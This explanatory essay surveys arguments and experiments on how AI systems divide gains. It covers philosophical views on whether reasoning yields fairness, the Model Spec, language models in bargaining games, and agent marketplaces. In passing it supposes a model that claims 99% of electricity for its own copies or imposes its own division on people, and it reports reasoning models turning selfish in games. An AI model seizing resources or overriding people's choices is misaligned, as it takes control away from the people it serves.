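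Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal. But a paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge the change only by the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer of them. A bargain might persuade it to switch even though an argument would not. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and all the paperclips it can find, but promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser agrees because this would leave more paperclips. Humans could in principle secure a commitment to fairness in the same way, if they still had something useful to the AI's goal.

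Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. When a biologist suggested that the paperclip maximiser might recognise a worthier goal, Häggström replied that making paperclips would then never have been its real goal. This reply assumes that agents can have fixed final goals, but humans may not have them, and AI systems trained on human writing may not either. If such a system became impartial through reflection, it might be working out values it had absorbed in training, so experiments on how reasoning changes models' offers can't settle whether reason alone would be enough.

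Häggström thinks reason could change the maximiser's goal only if there is an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it moves the agent to act on it. He cites a survey of philosophers in which 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 35% leaned towards the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate.

Even if all three are true, humans might not like the result. If the correct morality required maximising pleasure, an AI that followed it might convert all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and about a hundred billion other galaxies are used to maximise pleasure. Humans would have an excellent future under this division, but hardly anyone who took "impartial" to mean equal shares would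 arrive at it.

Petersen (2016) makes a more hopeful case in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Petersen argues that goals that suit humans are too complex to write down in advance, so a superintelligent AI would have to learn its final goals, which would require reasoning about them. Such an AI would also see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Petersen concludes that its reasoning about what to pursue could therefore be ethical from the start.

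The argument weakens the view of an AI as having one fixed goal and no way to question it. But a blurred line between agents doesn't determine how far an AI's concern should extend. Its goals might overlap almost completely with those of its copies and very little with those of humans, which would favour generosity to the copies.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the research group Forethought asks whether people would come to agree about what is good if superintelligent advisers helped them reflect. Each person might run billions of reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. Forethought doubts that they would agree, arguing that people agree today partly because they have reflected so little. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

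If there is a correct morality, it may look alien to most people, who might avoid learning it or learn it and not change their behavior. If there isn't, reflection involves too many open choices to lead everyone to the same conclusions. For example, each person must decide how much weight to give their initial intuitions and how far to follow an argument. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best. A human and an AI that both sincerely wanted a fair split could likewise disagree about the baseline or the number of parties without either making a logical error.

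Wealth might promote impartiality more than argument does, because someone with a weak wish to do good and ordinary personal wants will eventually run out of things to buy for themselves and give the rest away. Forethought thinks this has some force, but billionaires currently give away only about 6% of what their wealth could be expected to earn. Resources go to whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, and those may be for status or for more copies of oneself. Wealth would therefore not make an AI with insatiable goals of its own more generous.

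Reflecting agents might agree only partly, with each tending to end up at one of a limited number of goals. Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, says that alignment would then mean finding the good goals and starting an AI close enough to reach one of them. Developers would still have to judge which goals were good.

### Building in a standard

Developers can also decide what an AI should treat as fair and train it accordingly. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems resolve conflicts by approximating the agreement that the affected parties would reach under ideal conditions. The paper suggests, as one way to define this ideal, the agreement that maximizes the Nash product, which is the product of the parties' gains over a non-cooperative baseline.

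Reaching that agreement can take a lot of time and resources, so the AI chooses among shortcuts. It can bring people together to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, imagine what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, or apply a rule established in earlier cases. It picks the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting the time and resources the method uses.

These methods can select different divisions in the earlier choice between 50–50 and 20–100. If both fallbacks are zero, the Nash product is 2,500 for the equal division and 2,000 for the unequal one, so Nash bargaining selects the equal division. If the human's fallback is 10 and the AI's is 40, the products are 400 and 600, so it selects the unequal division. Levine and colleagues also suggest weighting everyone's welfare equally as a reasonable default when bargaining would take too many resources.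 Equal weighting favours the unequal division whatever the fallbacks are.

Subtracting a cost from a Nash product also brings back the problem of units. Suppose a simulated negotiation would raise the expected product from 2,400 to 2,500 at a cost of 60, so it is worth running. If we halve the numbers on the human's utility scale, the gain falls to 50 and the simulation is no longer worth running, although nobody's preferences have changed. The designers must therefore choose a scale as well as a baseline. They also make a moral choice when they require the agreement to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. Levine and colleagues don't claim to derive any of these choices from rationality, and they present contractualism as a way to stop one party from imposing its views on the others.

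OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) considers whether advanced AI could work out the right behaviour from a short instruction like "be helpful and safe". It grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it says that in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". A written standard also gives people something to criticise and revise.

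OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of them is a formula for dividing gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that these values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

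The Spec also limits what a model may do with its own moral conclusions. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences people have overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under this rule, a model that concluded that 99 copies of itself were entitled to 99% of some electricity could make the case to people, but it could not take the electricity. The rule would also stop a model from imposing a more equal division than people had chosen, even if its reasoning about fairness was better than theirs.

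## How language models and people divide gains in experiments

Researchers have studied how language models divide gains in practice by giving them bargaining games that economists designed for people. The results bear on whether better reasoning makes a trained system fairer, but they can't show what rationality requires, because a model's habits may come from human writing or from what its developers rewarded.

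### Offers in the ultimatum game

The simplest of these games is the ultimatum game. A proposer proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the textbook prediction is that the proposer keeps nearly everything. But human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, half is the most common offer, and responders often reject low offers even though this costs them money.

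A proposer can make a generous offer out of self-interest rather than a concern for fairness. Suppose responders reject half of all 10% offers but accept every 45% offer. A proposer then earns 45% of the sum on average by offering 10%, and 55% by offering 45%.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave the game to six language models. They varied the sum (from $10 to $10,000), whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other side was a person or an AI. They aimed for 50 answers in each condition. In separate questions, they asked for the smallest share the responder should accept.

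| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27B (Google) | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1, 32B version | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B (Meta) | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B (Meta) | 68% | 36% |

Within these averages, a single model's offers can vary widely with its role. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the larger Llama model offered about 92% of a $10 stake when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. The change of role explains this gap better than a standard of fairness would, since it is generous to give away one's own money but disloyal to give away a client's.

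Most of the models offered more to people than to AIs. The DeepSeek model offered people 27 percentage points more, but Gemma offered them 24 points less. Higher stakes made four of the six models less generous, while Gemma's offers rose and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. The smaller Llama model's offers fell by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in the sum.

When the models explained their offers, they often treated rejection as the main danger. The Mistral model advised one person to keep $1 and give the other side $9, to be more confident of getting something. Explanations like this may not show how a model arrived at its offer. Some models also said that a very generous split was a Nash equilibrium, which Araujo and Uhlig list as one of the models' mistakes. Such a split can be a Nash equilibrium if the responder would reject anything less, although it isn't subgame-perfect.

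GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook prediction, but if people reject offers below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, someone who followed its advice when facing another person would have lost about 92% of what they could have earned. Its explanations were based on a responder who would accept any positive amount, and its tiny offers are a best response to such a responder but not to most people.

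### Concessions and leverage

A single offer shows little about how a party bargains over time. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Every player started with 10 chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and either of the other two players could accept the offer.

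The researchers had 216 people play the game, then repeated the same starting positions with language models and with Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that inferred the other players' values from their decisions and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit. In the three-colour version, people realised 59% of the possible gains and OpenAI's GPT-4o realised 62%. The Bayesian agents realised 74% to 80%, depending on the version.

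People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, occasionally as many as five for one, and sometimes proposed trades that would have left them worse off. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave. Other players frequently refused their offers, but the trades that went through were valuable enough to make up for the refusals.

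Swapping equal numbers of chips can divide the gains unequally. Suppose one player values red chips at $0.20 and blue chips at $0.90, while another values red at $0.50 and blue at $0.40. If the first player trades five red chips for five of the second player's blue chips, the first gains $3.50 and the second gains $0.50. People couldn't see each other's values, so they may have equalised what they could see, as Roth and Malouf's players did with lottery tickets.

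Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how much a conceding model would lose to an extractive one. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and newer models bargain quite differently.

A party can also make concessions for no strategic reason. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a house sale in which the buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. People who played this game in an earlier study typically settled on $230,000, which divides the $10,000 surplus equally. The researchers had copies of four small OpenAI models negotiate with each other, 100 times per model. Two models had a median price of $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus. The medians for the other two were $226,300 and $228,500.

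The researchers then gave one or both sides better or worse alternatives to a deal, and more or less time pressure. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but that isn't what happened. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had a description of the house and its neighbourhood:

| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
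|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

o4-mini's sellers did better when they were weak, and three of the models got the same price for a weak seller as for a strong one. The description of the house had more influence on GPT-4.1-mini than leverage did. Without it, the median price was $225,000 in every situation, and with it the price was at least $230,000.

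These models ignored leverage, which humans might find reassuring in a powerful AI, but they weren't fair, since many of the deals gave one side the entire surplus. The models were also small. Shah and colleagues didn't test people in the situations with unequal power, but Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects did respond to their fallbacks, though less than theory predicts.

### Whether reasoning makes models fairer

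Some of the clearest evidence about reasoning comes from public goods games. In a typical version, four players each have 100 points and choose whether to keep them or put them in a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among the players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points they contribute, so each player earns more by keeping their points, whatever the others do.

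Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found in 2025 that models trained to reason before answering cooperated less in such games. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, compared with 20% for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Prompting GPT-4o to think step by step also made it less cooperative, which is better evidence that reasoning itself made the difference, because the model was the same. Li and Shirado called the pattern "calculated greed". In the same year, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a repeated public goods game in which they could choose to join a group whose members could punish one another. The o1 models struggled to cooperate, while some models without reasoning training cooperated at a high level throughout.

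These results are evidence against the idea that more thinking alone will make a model fairer. They do not show that the reasoning was mistaken, since keeping one's points is the best response in a single round.

The ultimatum offers fit this pattern only loosely. GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek model, both trained to reason, were among the three least generous models on average. But the DeepSeek model offered more than four times as much as GPT-5 mini, and Gemma, which was not trained to reason, offered less than the DeepSeek model. Qian and colleagues tried to make their models deliberate more by having them write several possible trades and then choose among them. This barely changed how much the groups gained.

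Some newer models are no more selfish than older ones. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 bargain with people over 100 points for up to three rounds. The first player made the offers in rounds one and three, and the second player in round two. Each round of delay cut the first player's share to 60% of its previous value and the second player's to 40%.

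Working backwards gives the textbook opening offer. In the third round, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 60 to them in the second round. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 in that round and could keep 40, which is worth 16 to them at the start. So a self-interested first player should open by offering 16. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games.

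By the textbook standard, GPT-5.4 also lost points through its responses to offers. It rejected about one in six of the opening offers people made, then made counteroffers that gave the other side 58 or 59 points on average. That left it about 42 points, which were worth about 17 after the delay. In 40 of 41 cases, the offer it had rejected was worth more to it than its own counteroffer. People sometimes do the same, and economists usually take it as a sign that they are willing to give up some of their own gains to punish unfairness. But a party that wanted to punish the other side would be unlikely to offer it more than half, so GPT-5.4 may have learned this behaviour from human examples or failed to account for how much value the delay would remove.

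Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 instructions that set out the rules of the game. By contrast, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, told ten models to maximise their own gains. Two copies of a model, playing a buyer and a seller, took turns proposing a price. In the full-information condition, both knew the buyer's value and the seller's cost. With a limit of two messages, this condition is an ultimatum game.

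Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement by its Nash product, scaled so that an equal split scores 1. A 70–30 split scores 0.84, a 90–10 split 0.36 and a 99–1 split 0.04. These are the average scores of agreements reached with full information:

| Model | At most two messages | At most six messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

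In the two-message game, all three models came close to the textbook outcome, in which the proposer takes almost everything, but in the six-message game they shared fairly evenly. The extra messages shouldn't matter to players who care only about their own gains. They lose nothing by waiting, and whoever makes the first offer also makes the last one, in the fifth message. That player can refuse everything until then and demand nearly the whole surplus.

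Some models did something like this. With full information, GPT-5.1 waited to make an offer in the fifth message in 57% of negotiations, compared with 17% when the two sides knew only whether a profitable deal existed. In about three quarters of these late offers, it demanded more than it had before. xAI's Grok 4.7 followed the textbook strategy even more closely. Its sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

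More capable models therefore divide the gains very differently from one another, even with the same selfish instructions. The same model can also behave quite differently in another setting. Claude Opus 5.5 shared evenly in the longer talks. Erdogan and colleagues also put copies of it in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without talking. When the copies knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, they realised 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew the exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many profitable trades failed and the share of gains realised fell to 64.1%.

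Talking can also correct an unfair demand. In one exchange of goods between two copies of GPT-5.1, one copy made a counteroffer that would have raised its share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%, and described it as "more balanced". The other copy objected, and they agreed on a more even deal.

Training could explain both the generosity and the greed. Developers typically adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to like polite, accommodating answers. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this makes some models give too much away. Qian and colleagues suggest similar causes, including training on cooperative conversations. Reasoning models are also trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, and the standard answer to an ultimatum problem in an economics course is to offer as little as possible. A model that recognises the problem may be giving that answer.

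Comparing newer models with older ones can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their data, their size and the behaviour their developers rewarded. A better test would be to train two copies of one model on the same data, rewarding only one for reasoning, and then have both play unfamiliar games with no textbook solution.

### Models that bargain for people

Language models already bargain on people's behalf, and a stronger one can get a larger share for its client. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees of the company, which makes the Claude models. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their AI agents then advertised the items, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000,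 and the employees later exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, a random half of the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the others used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the gap was around 13% of that. It would be a larger fraction of the surplus, since a seller who would have accepted $15 gains only $5 from a price of $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

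In one case, the same owner's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. The agents lacked the equal bargaining skill that Nash first assumed.

People whose model got them worse deals didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A group of people represented by a weaker AI system than the other side's could likewise accept a poor split and sincerely believe it was fair.

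These volunteers worked for the company that made the models, and little was at stake. The experiment also compared only two models, which differ in more than bargaining skill. But the price gap went in the same direction for buyers and sellers.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less.

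A more controlled experiment in September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), pointed the same way. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The researchers repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

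The market's main problem was that the agents often misjudged what participants wanted, rather than that they bargained badly. Each participant had ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on only 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. An agent can't secure a fair share of the gains for someone if it misjudges what that person values.

Instructions can greatly affect the division if they change how long an agent holds out. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied agents bargaining over supply contracts and separated the actual cost of delay to the client from how patient the prompt told the agent to be. The prompted patience, which whoever deploys the agent can set in a sentence, accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that their analysis could explain. An agent told to be aggressive, by contrast, can adopt an aggressive tone and still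 settle quickly.

In the same experiments, swapping which company's model was the buyer and which was the seller moved the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. The flagship model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, was the weakest seller against other companies' models, even though it is generally capable.

Yale researchers compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations to find out which does best and why. Newsroom America's announcement, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), calls the results some of the clearest so far but doesn't name the model that did best.

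Developers still have to decide how hard an agent should push. Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how an agent can be loyal to its client without taking unfair advantage of the other side, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article based on *Financial Times* reporting. Lawyers have professional rules on this, developed over a long time, but those rules assume that people on both sides can recognise a bad deal, which the participants in Project Deal often couldn't do.

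### How people treat an AI across the table

People also offer less to a party they believe is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an online experiment with 2,234 participants in the United States. Groups of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two members could make a deal that left out the third. Each group played ten rounds. All the players were human, but each saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI". Players couldn't see their own label.

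In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled human. The difference already appeared in the first proposals. When players labelled human had one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled AI made similar offers of 3.2 and 2.6 respectively, which is less surprising because they didn't know how they appeared to the others.

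Players labelled AI earned less than players labelled human, partly because they were left out of more deals. They took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. But about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms when they did take part, and they earned less even in deals that all three players accepted. The gap was almost twice as large when two of the three players were labelled human as when only one was.

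The label alone made the division unequal, as Schelling's sign on the blackboard did, without changing anyone's available moves or payoffs. Players may have thought that an AI deserves less, or they may have expected it to accept less. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though anyone who had encountered the more generous language models could reasonably expect an AI to accept less.

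The researchers told some groups that the AI players were acting independently and others that they were acting on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.16 per round in the first case and £0.15 in the second. Godazgar and colleagues couldn't rule out a modest effect, but they found little sign that people treated an AI better because it represented a person. Someone who sends an AI to bargain might therefore get a smaller share, even if the AI bargains exactly as they would have.

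Fu and colleagues used a real AI in the three-round game in which GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points. Their 78 participants at the University of Osaka played against other people, the AI, or the AI under a payment rule that could give the AI's earnings to another participant. As first players, they offered 41.7 points on average to people and 38.2 to the AI. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 games against people and 9 of 130 against the AI. When another participant could receive the AI's earnings, the average offer was almost the same, at 38.3.

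Participants seemed to respond differently when the AI's earnings might go to a person. In that case they accepted 98% of its offers below 50 points, compared with 86% of such offers from the AI otherwise and 85% from other people. One explanation is that they didn't want to punish a bystander by rejecting. But the researchers had told them only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have accepted for their own sake.

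These participants had no third party to turn to, unlike the players in the other experiment, and the difference between their offers to people and to the AI was smaller, at 3.5 points out of 100. People may find it easier to shortchange an AI when they can deal with someone else instead. In both experiments, the AI needed the people it faced, so they could give it less at little risk to themselves.
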